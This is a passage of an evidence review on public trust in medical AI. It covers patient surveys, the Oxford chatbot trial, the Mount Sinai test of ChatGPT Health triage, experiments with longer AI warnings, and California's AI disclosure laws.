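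Gallup also asked the doctors to guess how their patients felt, and only 36% thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions. That is 20 points below the patients' own answers, according to *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026). Yesil argues that health systems could delay useful tools by overestimating patients' scepticism. But the patients' figure depends on a clinician being able to overrule the AI, so doctors who pictured software acting alone might have guessed about right. The 36% also doesn't measure the doctors' own comfort with AI-driven decisions.

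ARISE, a research network that studies clinical AI, published a much lower figure in October. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that only about a quarter of US adults were comfortable with healthcare providers using AI. A Pew Research Center survey released the same month falls in between. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60% would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, so at most 40% would be comfortable.

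People were most comfortable with AI in Gallup's question, even though its wording gives AI the most power by having it make the decision. This is probably because the question also says that a clinician can overrule the AI. A provider who "uses" AI might be doing anything from dictating notes to copying out a diagnosis, and the word "relied" in Pew's question suggests a doctor who has stopped checking. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that people in the Pew survey were open to AI for tasks as different as scheduling and diagnosis, as long as a human reviewed the work.

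How a survey treats undecided people also affects its results. Nearly a third of Handler and colleagues' respondents were neutral about their provider using AI. If they had been forced to choose and had split evenly, the comfortable share would have risen from about 25% to about 40% without any change in opinion.

These explanations are plausible, but comparing surveys cannot prove them because the surveys also differed in their samples and timing. Proving them would require an experiment that gave different wordings to random halves of one sample. Bracic and colleagues came close to this when they randomly varied the clinician's presence, and their result supports the view that human involvement accounts for some of the gap.

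People also respond more warmly to a specific AI tool than to AI in general. TUN's *Most Patients Trust Doctors Over AI, but Welcome Cancer-Detecting Tech* describes two national surveys in which people trusted doctors far more than AI for health decisions, but were more hopeful once they saw an example of a tool that helps detect early signs of cervical cancer. The example also described a benefit and kept the doctor involved, so it isn't clear how much its specificity mattered.

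In Handler and colleagues' data, people who had already used AI for healthcare trusted it more. Of these, 36.6% had a lot of trust or more in its reading of lab tests and scans, compared with 10.4% of everyone else. This may partly be because people who trust AI are more likely to try it. The Fujian survey found no link between trust and people's self-rated understanding of AI, but feeling that one understands a tool is different from having used it.

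Patients' views of AI also depend on the medical situation. epocrates' *Patient trust in AI-supported care depends on context, clinician control* (2026) summarises two workshops in which 34 Australians rated imaginary cases from 0 to 7. In long-term care, average trust fell from 5.1 to 4.4 when participants knew less about how the AI and their data would be used and which organisations were involved. In short-term care, perceived benefit rose from 5.2 to 6.0 with similar uncertainty, because participants cared more about fast, possibly lifesaving treatment. The Atlanta clinicians were warier of AI with sicker patients, but the two findings may not conflict, because the clinicians' survey asked about trust and a person can expect a large benefit from a tool without trusting it much.

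### How AI affects trust in the doctor

Patients find an AI visit more attractive when a clinician is involved, but they may be less drawn to a clinician who uses AI. Pasquini reports that 47% of Americans in the Pew survey expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while 10% expected AI to improve it.

Moritz Reis of the University of Würzburg and colleagues tested how people judge a doctor who mentions AI. They showed people fictitious advertisements for family doctors, with statements about using AI for diagnosis, treatment or administration, according to HealthDay's *Survey Reveals Public Has Negative Perceptions of Physicians Using AI* (2025). Respondents used a five-point scale to rate the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy, and their own willingness to make an appointment. The 1,276 respondents were all US adults, according to Patient Care's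 *Study Sheds Light on Public Perception of Physicians Who Use AI*.

*Clinicians Who Tout Use of AI Risk Undermining Patient Trust, Study Finds* (Halsey, 2025) reports that doctors who mentioned AI received lower ratings on all four measures than those who did not. The differences were statistically significant, although in a sample of this size even a fairly small drop can be.

Fear of a wrong diagnosis cannot fully explain the lower ratings, because doctors were also rated lower when the AI handled paperwork, which involves no diagnosis. People may have taken the mention of AI as a sign that the doctor was cutting corners or would pay them less attention. An advertisement is also an odd place to learn that a doctor uses AI. A doctor who explains during a visit what the software does, and checks its output in front of the patient, might make a better impression.

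The two experiments are compatible because they compare different things. Bracic and colleagues' respondents had to accept AI and could only choose whether a clinician was also involved, whereas Reis and colleagues' respondents could prefer a doctor who never mentioned AI. Real patients often don't know that their doctor uses AI. In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026), 72% of US adults said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them. If doctors who disclose their use of AI lose patients to those who don't, few will disclose it unless rules require everyone to.

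An AI that openly disagrees with the doctor may further damage patients' trust. Shannon (2026), in *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*, describes a study in which people had a stress-management session with an LLM-simulated doctor. When an AI disagreed with this doctor, participants saw the doctor as lazier and more uncertain.

Disagreement would understandably make a doctor look uncertain, but it is less clear why it would make one look lazy. The participants were also judging software that played a doctor in a session about stress. People who know and like their own physician may be more forgiving.

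If the effect carries over to real clinics, it creates a problem for oversight. Gallup's respondents accepted AI because a clinician could overrule it, but a doctor who expects to look bad for disagreeing with the AI may follow wrong advice or keep the disagreement from the patient.

### Imagined visits and claims that patients cannot check

In Bracic and colleagues' experiment, the researchers stipulated that an AI was better than a specialist. In a clinic, the patient would hear this from the company that sells the software or the hospital that bought it, and couldn't tell from the claim alone whether it was true. Trust based on such a claim would probably fail Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust, because patients would presumably keep trusting the AI if it got worse but the claim stayed the same.

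Reading the AI's answers may not help patients judge their accuracy much either. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports three experiments, with about 100 people each, in which participants considered AI-generated answers as valid as doctors' even when the AI's answers had low accuracy. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that does not make the remaining ones easier for patients to spot. Patients have similar difficulty judging doctors. Bracic and colleagues note that trust in a doctor is associated more with the doctor's perceived empathy and communication than directly with competence.

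FDA approval had only about a third of the effect of the strongest performance claim, even though the FDA can examine evidence that a patient cannot. This makes sense if respondents believed the claim, as the survey invited them to. A real patient who doubted the claim would probably care more about who had verified it. The published averages do not show whether respondents gave a performance claim more weight when the FDA had also approved the AI.

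The imaginary visits also all cost the same, and none involved a longer wait to see a clinician. Someone who insists on a clinician in a survey might settle for the booth if the next appointment were three weeks away.

People already use AI for health questions more than their stated trust in it would suggest. One in four US adults had used it for health information or advice, according to a survey of more than 5,500 people that West Health and Gallup carried out in late 2025 (West Health, 2026). Only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of such information, according to Gallup, and 11% of recent users said that AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. Looking something up is a smaller step than accepting a diagnosis, and many of these people went on to see a doctor. But they used AI despite low trust, so surveys of comfort may underestimate how many patients would go along with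 it in a clinic.

Patients who have just had a real visit with AI, such as an interview with a pre-visit chatbot, can give better evidence than people imagining one. Bracic and colleagues' respondents also answered in December 2024, when fewer people had tried AI for their health. Vaidya reports that patients have since grown more comfortable with AI making clinical decisions, so a clinician's presence might matter less if the experiment were repeated today.

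## People who ask a chatbot about symptoms: the Oxford trial and the ChatGPT Health test

Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad headache has to give it the right information, understand the answer, and decide whether to see a doctor. Two studies published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 came closer to testing these skills than experiments in which people choose between imaginary clinic visits, which test none of them. In the first, members of the public used chatbots to work out what to do in medical scenarios. In the second, researchers sent case descriptions to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, and checked how soon it advised each patient to get care.

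### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and used ten scenarios written by doctors. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. In another, a new mother is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the person should do next, such as see a GP or go to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked, typically a search engine.

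When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right next step in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

The fall from 95% to 34% attracted the most attention, but the scores for choosing the next step probably matter more to patients, who can get to hospital in time without knowing the name of their illness. A participant who passed on every fact and followed the model's advice exactly would have been right only about 56% of the time. Perfect communication would therefore have raised participants' scores by about 12 percentage points, and the remaining errors came from the models' judgement of urgency.

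Some doctors think patients are still better off with these tools. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, that their advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. The trial doesn't contradict him, because people in the control group could search the web. But it suggests that using one of these three models instead of a web search would not have improved people's decisions.

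Participants were also acting out someone else's illness. A person with a real headache can notice new symptoms and has more reason to keep asking questions, but may be too ill or frightened to describe their symptoms well, and either effect could be large.

The scores are now out of date. All three models are from 2024, and OpenAI told Riddle that it had since corrected some of the problems in the version tested. The ways the conversations failed are more likely to have persisted, because some of the failures began with the user.

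### How the conversations failed

The researchers closely read the conversations in 30 cases. They found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information (Nature Asia, 2026). The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* adds that small changes in a question could produce very different answers, and that users struggled to tell good suggestions from the bad ones mixed in with them.

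Riddle describes two participants who had the same scenario, a life-threatening headache. One wrote that it was "the worst headache I've ever had", and the model told them to go straight to the emergency room. The other didn't use those words, and the model suggested aspirin and staying at home. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Andrew Bean said. Patients don't know which details matter to a doctor either, so doctors learn to ask how a headache started and how it compares with earlier ones.

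The second participant had little chance of catching this mistake. Aspirin and rest is sensible advice for most headaches, and nothing in the answer showed that it depended on a missing fact. Following it was over-reliance, but more scepticism would not have helped much unless it had prompted the participant to give more detail.

When the chatbot's answer contained both good and bad suggestions, users could drop the correct diagnosis or choose a wrong one. The trial's main scores don't show how common each error was, because they record only whether the user's final answer was right.

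Developers may not be able to find such failures without testing with real people, as Bean and colleagues did with over a thousand participants. They compared their results with standard tests of medical knowledge and with conversations in which software played the patient, and neither predicted how people would do. Simulated patients may be too good at reporting symptoms.

### How the ChatGPT Health test worked

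OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing it two days later. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) examined how well it handled triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. According to their log, the service was running on gpt-5-mini at the time.

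They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. For each of these 60 cases, three physicians used clinical guidelines to choose among four levels of urgency:

- **A:** stay at home and watch the symptoms
- **B:** have an appointment in the next few weeks
- **C:** be seen in the next 24–48 hours
- **D:** leave for the emergency department immediately

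Half the cases had a single correct level. In the other half, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

The researchers then made 16 variations of each case by varying four details. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. The message might include someone else's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and it might mention an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport. Sixty cases with 16 variations each gave 960 responses.

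ChatGPT Health was most accurate in cases of intermediate urgency. In the cases with one correct urgency level, it chose that level for 93% of patients who needed a doctor within weeks and 77% of those who needed one within 24–48 hours. It was right for only 35% of patients who could have stayed at home; it told the rest to see a doctor. It rated 52% of emergencies too low, advising those patients to see a doctor within 24–48 hours.

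The 52% represents 33 of 64 responses, which came from four cases about two conditions. These were a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart, ChatGPT Health sent every patient to the emergency department. The test therefore showed a serious weakness with two conditions that get worse over time, but we can't use it to estimate what share of all emergencies the service would miss.

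### When relatives play symptoms down

A friend or relative who says not to worry can make a patient delay care, and might influence a chatbot too. In the cases with two acceptable levels, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses when the message included someone else's opinion, four times as often as when it did not (8 of 240). Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7, from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases.

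The effect was less alarming than it sounds, because some of the added opinions were false alarms, only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 shifts that followed an opinion stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In cases that clearly needed care within 48 hours or sooner, ChatGPT Health gave too low a rating slightly less often with the opinion (13%) than without it (18%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The test gives no good evidence that a relative's reassurance can stop ChatGPT Health from recognising an emergency, although it included only four emergency cases, too few to rule this out.

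The patient's race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful difference between Black and white patients.

### Answers that named the danger and advised waiting

ChatGPT Health often identified the warning signs it failed to act on. In an asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Another answer, quoted in the test's supplement, identified "early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" and noted that the patient was alert and keeping down sips of fluid, but also recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

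Test results sometimes seemed to make ChatGPT Health's advice worse. All five errors on ketoacidosis came when the message included test results, and ChatGPT Health sometimes described the normal results as reassuring. When the message gave only symptoms, it advised all 16 patients to go to the emergency department. For minor illnesses, test results helped, reducing unnecessary advice to see a doctor from 95% to 34%, but most people at home don't have such results.

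A careful reader could notice that an answer names a dangerous condition but recommends waiting. To recognize this as a mistake, the reader must know that ketoacidosis is an emergency even when it is "mild", which they would probably learn quickly by looking it up. The asthma patient would have a harder time, because being able to speak in full sentences is a good sign, and the patient would have to judge how much weight to give it.

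ChatGPT Health's suicide safeguard was also hard to predict. It is meant to show a banner with a crisis line when a user may be at risk. For one patient who had thought of a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained no test results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal results. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that people cannot learn when to rely on a system that behaves this inconsistently.

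They also describe the banner as inverted, appearing more reliably when patients had not identified a method. The evidence for this is weaker. In the supplement, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses about active suicidal thoughts with a method and 23 of 96 without one. Each total came from a single scenario. The banner appeared in only 2 of 32 responses about passive thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up. It was clearly unreliable, but the counts don't establish that it appeared more reliably for people at lower risk.

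### OpenAI's reply and the dispute over format

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access while OpenAI worked on safety.

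The test did rule out such a conversation. Its prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter, even if it would normally ask questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the test was, if anything, generous, because patients describe their symptoms less clearly than doctors do. The Oxford trial supports them on that point, but a good follow-up question could also have brought out a fact that changed the advice.

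Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. They ran the 60 cases, without the added opinions and other variations, through six later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They had no access to ChatGPT Health. The table gives the share of responses that rated the same four emergencies too low.

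| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

The answers in the last row were more cautious than you would think from the result, which looks as bad as ChatGPT Health's. A typical reply to the ketoacidosis patient without test results was to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The scale has no level for "today", so the two LLMs that scored the answers put this under "within 24–48 hours". When the models had to answer the same message by picking a letter, they chose the emergency department every time.

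In an earlier version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that models triaged better when allowed to respond naturally. They withdrew that general claim after the larger experiment, in which free-text answers to patient-style messages scored slightly worse overall. They also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it.

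A physician who reviewed some of the answers for them did not think the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department. The three physicians in the original study thought the patient did, and they cited guidelines. If the reviewer is right, most of the responses counted in the 52% were not errors. Even then, ChatGPT Health gave too low a rating in 5 of its 32 responses about ketoacidosis, and nobody in the dispute defends those ratings.

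The later models also did better with the original prompt, so the format does not explain everything. They recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient with test results in all 12 responses, whereas ChatGPT Health had advised waiting in 13 of 16. For the asthma patient with symptoms alone, they recommended the emergency department in only 4 of 12. The later models were also larger than gpt-5-mini in some cases and had more time to reason, so newer training may not be the only reason for the improvement.

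### What changed with later models

Nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford trial with newer models, so it is unclear whether people now make better decisions with a chatbot than with a search engine. The models' own answers have become safer in some tests. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark of respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 rated 8% of high-risk cases too low, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. These cases differ from Mount Sinai's, so the 8% can't be compared directly with the 52%. *Sense and Sensitivity*, a benchmark from September 2026, found that even strong models missed needed care and changed their recommendations when the wording of a patient's message varied in clinically irrelevant ways.

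The Oxford participants often left out important facts, and newer chatbots still don't reliably ask for them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July with four vague opening messages. One patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and revealed only later that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin. None of the models asked this patient about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions.

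The exception was a patient who opened with "chest hurt", and all three models began their replies with emergency warning signs and questions. Similarly, the Oxford participant who mentioned the "worst headache" got the right advice. People whose dangerous illness sounds ordinary are still the most likely to get advice too early.

This changed when the models had a short instruction to ask about urgency first. None of the 12 conversations then opened with home care advice, and every first reply asked at least three relevant questions. Even so, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient the question that mattered, which was about long-term illness or medicines. In *CARE-Bench*, a larger test of 11 models by Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), models with a basic instruction asked for more information in only 33.5% of the responses where that was the right step.

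The strongest evidence that chatbots diagnose better when they ask questions comes from people with real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a Google chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, while the other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers counted a list as accurate if its top five included a diagnosis the user reported receiving from a health professional. Accuracy was on average about 28% higher in the four versions that asked questions.

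This supports family physician Kenny Lin's argument in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that chatbots must get better at asking for facts patients don't know are relevant. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not what users did afterwards. In the Oxford trial, a correct suggestion from the chatbot often didn't lead users to the right answer.

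### What people without medical training can judge

*What's the Difference?* (2026) argues that lay users have few independent grounds for checking a chatbot's medical advice because they have no training in interpreting symptoms or weighing one diagnosis against another. Some training does not solve the problem. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers in straightforward cases, but also 58.7% of its wrong ones, so they could only partly tell the two apart.

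*Between Knowledge and Care* (2026) examined what patients with type 2 diabetes value in a chatbot's answers and what physicians find wrong with them. Chen, Meng and colleagues collected 784 questions that 21 patients in northern China remembered asking AI tools. Seven physicians chose 66 representative questions and scored the answers of four models (GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and ERNIE Bot 4.5) out of 120. Answers to factual questions, such as whether diabetes can be cured, averaged 99 points, while answers about how to use medicines averaged 88.

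The physicians worried most about what the answers left out. One answer listed the side effects of metformin, a common diabetes drug, but played down the need to stop it before a scan that uses contrast dye. Another gave the pros and cons of a ketogenic diet without clearly warning people with kidney disease against it. A patient could check every sentence in such an answer, find them all true, and still not learn about the risk.

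Chen, Meng and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" for the way polished, confident language can make medical advice seem more authoritative than it is. One physician said an answer might sound professional but miss "the context that makes an answer safe". A person who writes clearly about insulin has usually studied it, but an LLM can write just as fluently when it is wrong, so good writing is a much weaker clue to an LLM's expertise than to a person's.

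The study used models that have since been replaced. It also did not test this illusion on patients, who never rated the answers the physicians scored. The evidence for the illusion is mainly the physicians' impressions and the patients' tendency to trust AI that seemed helpful and responsive. The idea is consistent with the earlier experiments in which people considered inaccurate AI answers as valid as doctors' answers.

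Patients were better judges of whether an answer suited them. On a ten-point scale, they gave AI 9.1 for convenience but 5.6 for personalisation and 5.1 for psychological support, and the physicians made the same two complaints. People can also notice when an answer gets their history wrong or contradicts itself. One DeepSeek answer advised checking blood glucose at least four times a day but also said that once was enough for stable patients. A patient may not know which advice is right, but can see the conflict and ask a doctor.

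A chatbot's stated confidence is little help in spotting its mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked for a confidence rating with each recommendation. Of the 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 emergencies whose urgency the chatbots underestimated. A general notice that AI can make mistakes, the starting point for the experiment in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), doesn't help users identify which answers to doubt either.

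Real use offers more chances to catch an error than a single answer does. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks and found that they used LLMs throughout their care, including to prepare for appointments and make sense of what clinicians had told them. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard, recommended these uses to Riddle but discouraged people from using chatbots to triage emergencies. The diabetes patients said they would follow their doctor if the AI disagreed. That protects someone who already has an appointment, but a person who follows a chatbot's advice to take aspirin and stay at home may not speak to a doctor until the headache gets worse.

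## Warnings and disclosure to patients

Patients often can't tell from an AI's answer whether it is wrong, so they may need a warning that the AI makes mistakes, and perhaps what kind. They may also need a disclosure that AI wrote what they are reading, since they might not guess this when a message arrives under their doctor's name. Chatbot companies already show a short warning, and California requires disclosure in some messages from clinics.

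### An experiment with longer warnings

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Jiawei Zhou and colleagues compared the usual short disclaimer with four longer warnings. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed answers from 500 US adults recruited online.

A comparison group of 116 people saw only the words "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card named a risk, showed a health conversation with an inappropriate AI reply, and explained what was wrong with the reply. In one conversation, a person says they and their partner are thinking of starting a family, and the AI assumes the partner is a husband.

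Some participants read cards about the risks of LLMs in general, and others read cards about risks specific to health. In each group, some cards also explained why these risks arise, for example that an LLM generates text from probabilities and that its sources are hard to trace.

Everyone then read the same five conversations with GPT-5.2 about prediabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and eating habits. Afterwards they rated how much they trusted AI for health information and how confident they were in deciding when to use it.

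Trust averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale among people who had read the cards and 3.13 in the comparison group, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (*d* = −0.45). The cards seem to have reduced every kind of trust the researchers asked about, including willingness to act on the AI's advice and belief in its honesty.

Health-specific cards reduced trust more than general ones (*d* = −0.26). Both sets used health conversations as examples, so mentioning health can't explain the difference. But the risks came from two different published lists, and the health list may have been more worrying. Explaining why LLMs make mistakes had a similar estimated effect (*d* = −0.21) that narrowly missed statistical significance, so the experiment provides little evidence that health-specific wording matters more than explanation.

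Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Those who read them were slightly less confident (3.85 against 3.97), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.35 to +0.07, so any increase is likely to be very small.

In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, telling people to be sceptical had no effect on their trust. The cards may have worked better because they showed people specific mistakes. One participant had thought some of the replies were fine "before it was pointed out what was wrong with them". However, participants rated their trust soon after reading about AI's faults, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted. The experiment can't show whether the short disclaimer helps, because no group went without a warning.

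### Differences by AI literacy and task

In the comparison group, people who knew least about LLMs trusted them most and were the most confident about when to rely on them. The cards reduced trust most among the least informed people, bringing their trust closer to that of better-informed people. Confidence rose only among people with high AI literacy, and fell most among people who said they disliked tasks that need a lot of thought.

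The measure of AI literacy was crude. It had two multiple-choice questions, one about what an LLM does and one about how to treat the information it provides. One wrong answer to the second question was that an LLM's answers are "always more trustworthy" than anything on the internet. People who chose it counted as less literate, so the link between low literacy and high trust is partly built into the measure.

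The researchers ran at least ten tests for differences of this kind. The finding about literacy and confidence (*p* = .001) would remain significant after a correction for that many tests, but the findings about literacy and trust (*p* = .033) and about dislike of thinking (*p* = .019) would not.

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be using an LLM and a traditional search engine for five health tasks. The table shows how much the cards shifted their preference away from the LLM.

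| Task | Effect of the cards (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Managing daily life with a condition or impairment | −0.30 | −0.51 to −0.10 |
| Answering medical questions | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |
| Therapeutic support for mental health | −0.25 | −0.44 to −0.04 |
| Advice on a healthy lifestyle | −0.11 | −0.30 to 0.09 |
| Companionship | −0.07 | −0.26 to 0.14 |

Only the first two effects were significant in the main test, although the effect on mental health support was nearly as large. Companionship was the only task for which people preferred the LLM whichever warning they had seen. This isn't surprising, since a list of web pages can't hold a conversation. Cards about false or inappropriate answers might also do little to deter people who want someone to talk to.

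### Why lower trust is not better calibration

A warning can reduce trust without helping people tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 90 of them correctly, and a user follows every answer. After reading a general warning, the user rejects 20 answers at random. On average, 18 of those will be correct and two wrong, so over-reliance falls from ten cases to eight, while under-reliance rises from zero to 18.

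Now suppose the warning is that the chatbot is weak on drug doses. Twenty of the questions are about doses, and the chatbot got eight wrong. A user who rejects all 20 answers avoids eight errors and loses 12 correct answers. Both users reject the same number of answers and might give the same ratings on a trust questionnaire, but the second user is much better calibrated. Rejecting a correct answer does less harm if the user then asks a pharmacist.

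Zhou and colleagues' results cannot show which of these users their participants resembled. Participants read conversations that the researchers had scripted and never had to accept or reject an answer, so the study did not score whether people followed right answers and rejected wrong ones. These conversations could not have supported such scoring anyway, because no health professional had validated the AI's replies.

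A person can be confident in deciding when to use AI and still be wrong, so confidence doesn't show that their trust is well calibrated. The researchers counted a rise in confidence as success, but if the people who know least about LLMs are the most confident, a fall may have been better for some participants.

Participants' comments suggest that many didn't know what to do with the warning. They often wrote that people should be careful and verify important information, but rarely said what they would verify or how. One concluded that AI "can not be trusted". Others didn't think the warning applied to them. One said that the AI in the examples was much worse than any they had used, and another attributed the difference to paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. The AI they used may have been better, but paying for a subscription doesn't help anyone identify which answers are still wrong.

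Zhou and colleagues point out that a warning about smoking implies an obvious action, quitting, but a warning about a chatbot does not, because the same chatbot may explain a test result well and advise badly on medicines. They suggest that a warning should say why a particular kind of question is hard for the AI, where else to look, and when to see a professional.

They also argue that the usual advice to state risks in numbers doesn't work for LLMs, because people can ask anything and nobody can say how often a prompt leads to harm. That is true of chatbots in general, but researchers can measure errors on a narrow task, as the Mount Sinai team did when it counted how often ChatGPT Health underestimated an asthma emergency. A warning based on such a test would be far more useful to someone with asthma than "AI can make mistakes", although the company would have to update it whenever the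 model changed.

### California's notice law

California's AB 3030 requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI produced a written or spoken message about their health, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)*. The law covers a message explaining a blood test, but not one about a bill or an appointment. It took effect on 1 January 2025 (*State Member Board Briefs*, 2025).

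Each message must include a notice that generative AI produced it, and clear instructions for contacting a human. The position of the notice depends on the type of message:

- **Letters and emails:** prominently at the beginning
- **Online chats:** on display throughout
- **Audio:** spoken at the start and the end
- **Video:** on display throughout

The contact instructions give patients a way to act on their doubts, which many of Zhou and colleagues' participants lacked. But the law doesn't require the notice to explain what AI gets wrong, so patients must decide for themselves when a call is worthwhile.

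Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed the message. This exemption probably covers most AI-drafted replies to patients' questions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in trials in working clinics, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. Editing the drafts meant reading them, so a Californian clinic could have sent the same replies without mentioning AI.

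There is a good case for the exemption. It gives clinics a reason to have someone check what the AI writes, and a notice might lead patients to doubt advice their doctor has already corrected. But the law doesn't specify how careful the review must be. A legal commentary on LexBlog urges providers not to let the review become a formality, and notes concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security. A clinician can miss an error in a fluent draft, and a patient who thinks the doctor wrote the message has less reason to look for one.

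AB 3030 also leaves out many uses of AI that patients might want to know about. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from an AI assistant and explains it in person doesn't have to give notice, because the doctor hasn't used AI to generate a message. The law doesn't cover someone who asks ChatGPT about a headache at home, because no clinic is involved. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) confirms that the state's Medical Practice Act doesn't require doctors to tell patients that they use AI, although other laws may apply, such as privacy rules on recording a visit. Patients in California may therefore have to ask, although most Americans say it is very important for a provider to tell them.

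### Later laws and vetoed bills

AB 3030 was still in force in autumn 2026. The text of a newer law, AB 1979, describes AB 3030's notice requirement as existing law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). The governor signed AB 1979 on 30 September. It prohibits clinics from letting AI perform alone any clinical task that legally requires a licence, and requires them to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgement when AI informs care. It also extends medical privacy rules to companies that offer healthcare chatbots. It does not require clinics to tell patients anything new about AI.

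AB 489, in the version in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), prohibits an AI system's advertising and functions from using words that imply its advice comes from a licensed human professional. Each use of such a word counts as a separate violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. A chatbot that calls itself "Dr Lee" would probably break it, but one that answers medical questions without claiming any qualification would not, even if the user never learned how it works.

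The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* interprets AB 489 much more broadly than its wording suggests. It tells psychologists to clearly identify any AI-generated content, including reports and treatment summaries that AI only partly produced. The Board also expects them to check that content. A psychologist at a clinic who reviews an AI-drafted message could therefore be exempt from notifying the patient under AB 3030, but still have to identify the AI's contribution under the Board's advice.

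Another California law from 2025, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which some people use when they are lonely or distressed. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, the law requires a notice that the user is talking to a chatbot if a reasonable person might be misled. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that advocates say this standard is vague and invites disputes. The notice would also not help someone who knows they are talking to software but trusts its advice too much.

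Two bills that would have gone further failed in 2026. One of them, SB 903, would have required therapists to tell clients and get their consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session, according to a California Senate press release. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) lists the bill as vetoed on 30 September.

AB 2575 might have done more for appropriate distrust. An April draft, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), would have required clinics to give details of each AI tool used in patient care to the staff who used it or the patients it might affect. The details included which patients the tool was intended for, its known risks and limitations, and how well its training data represented different groups. A patient could have learned, for example, that a skin-lesion tool was trained on few photographs of dark skin.

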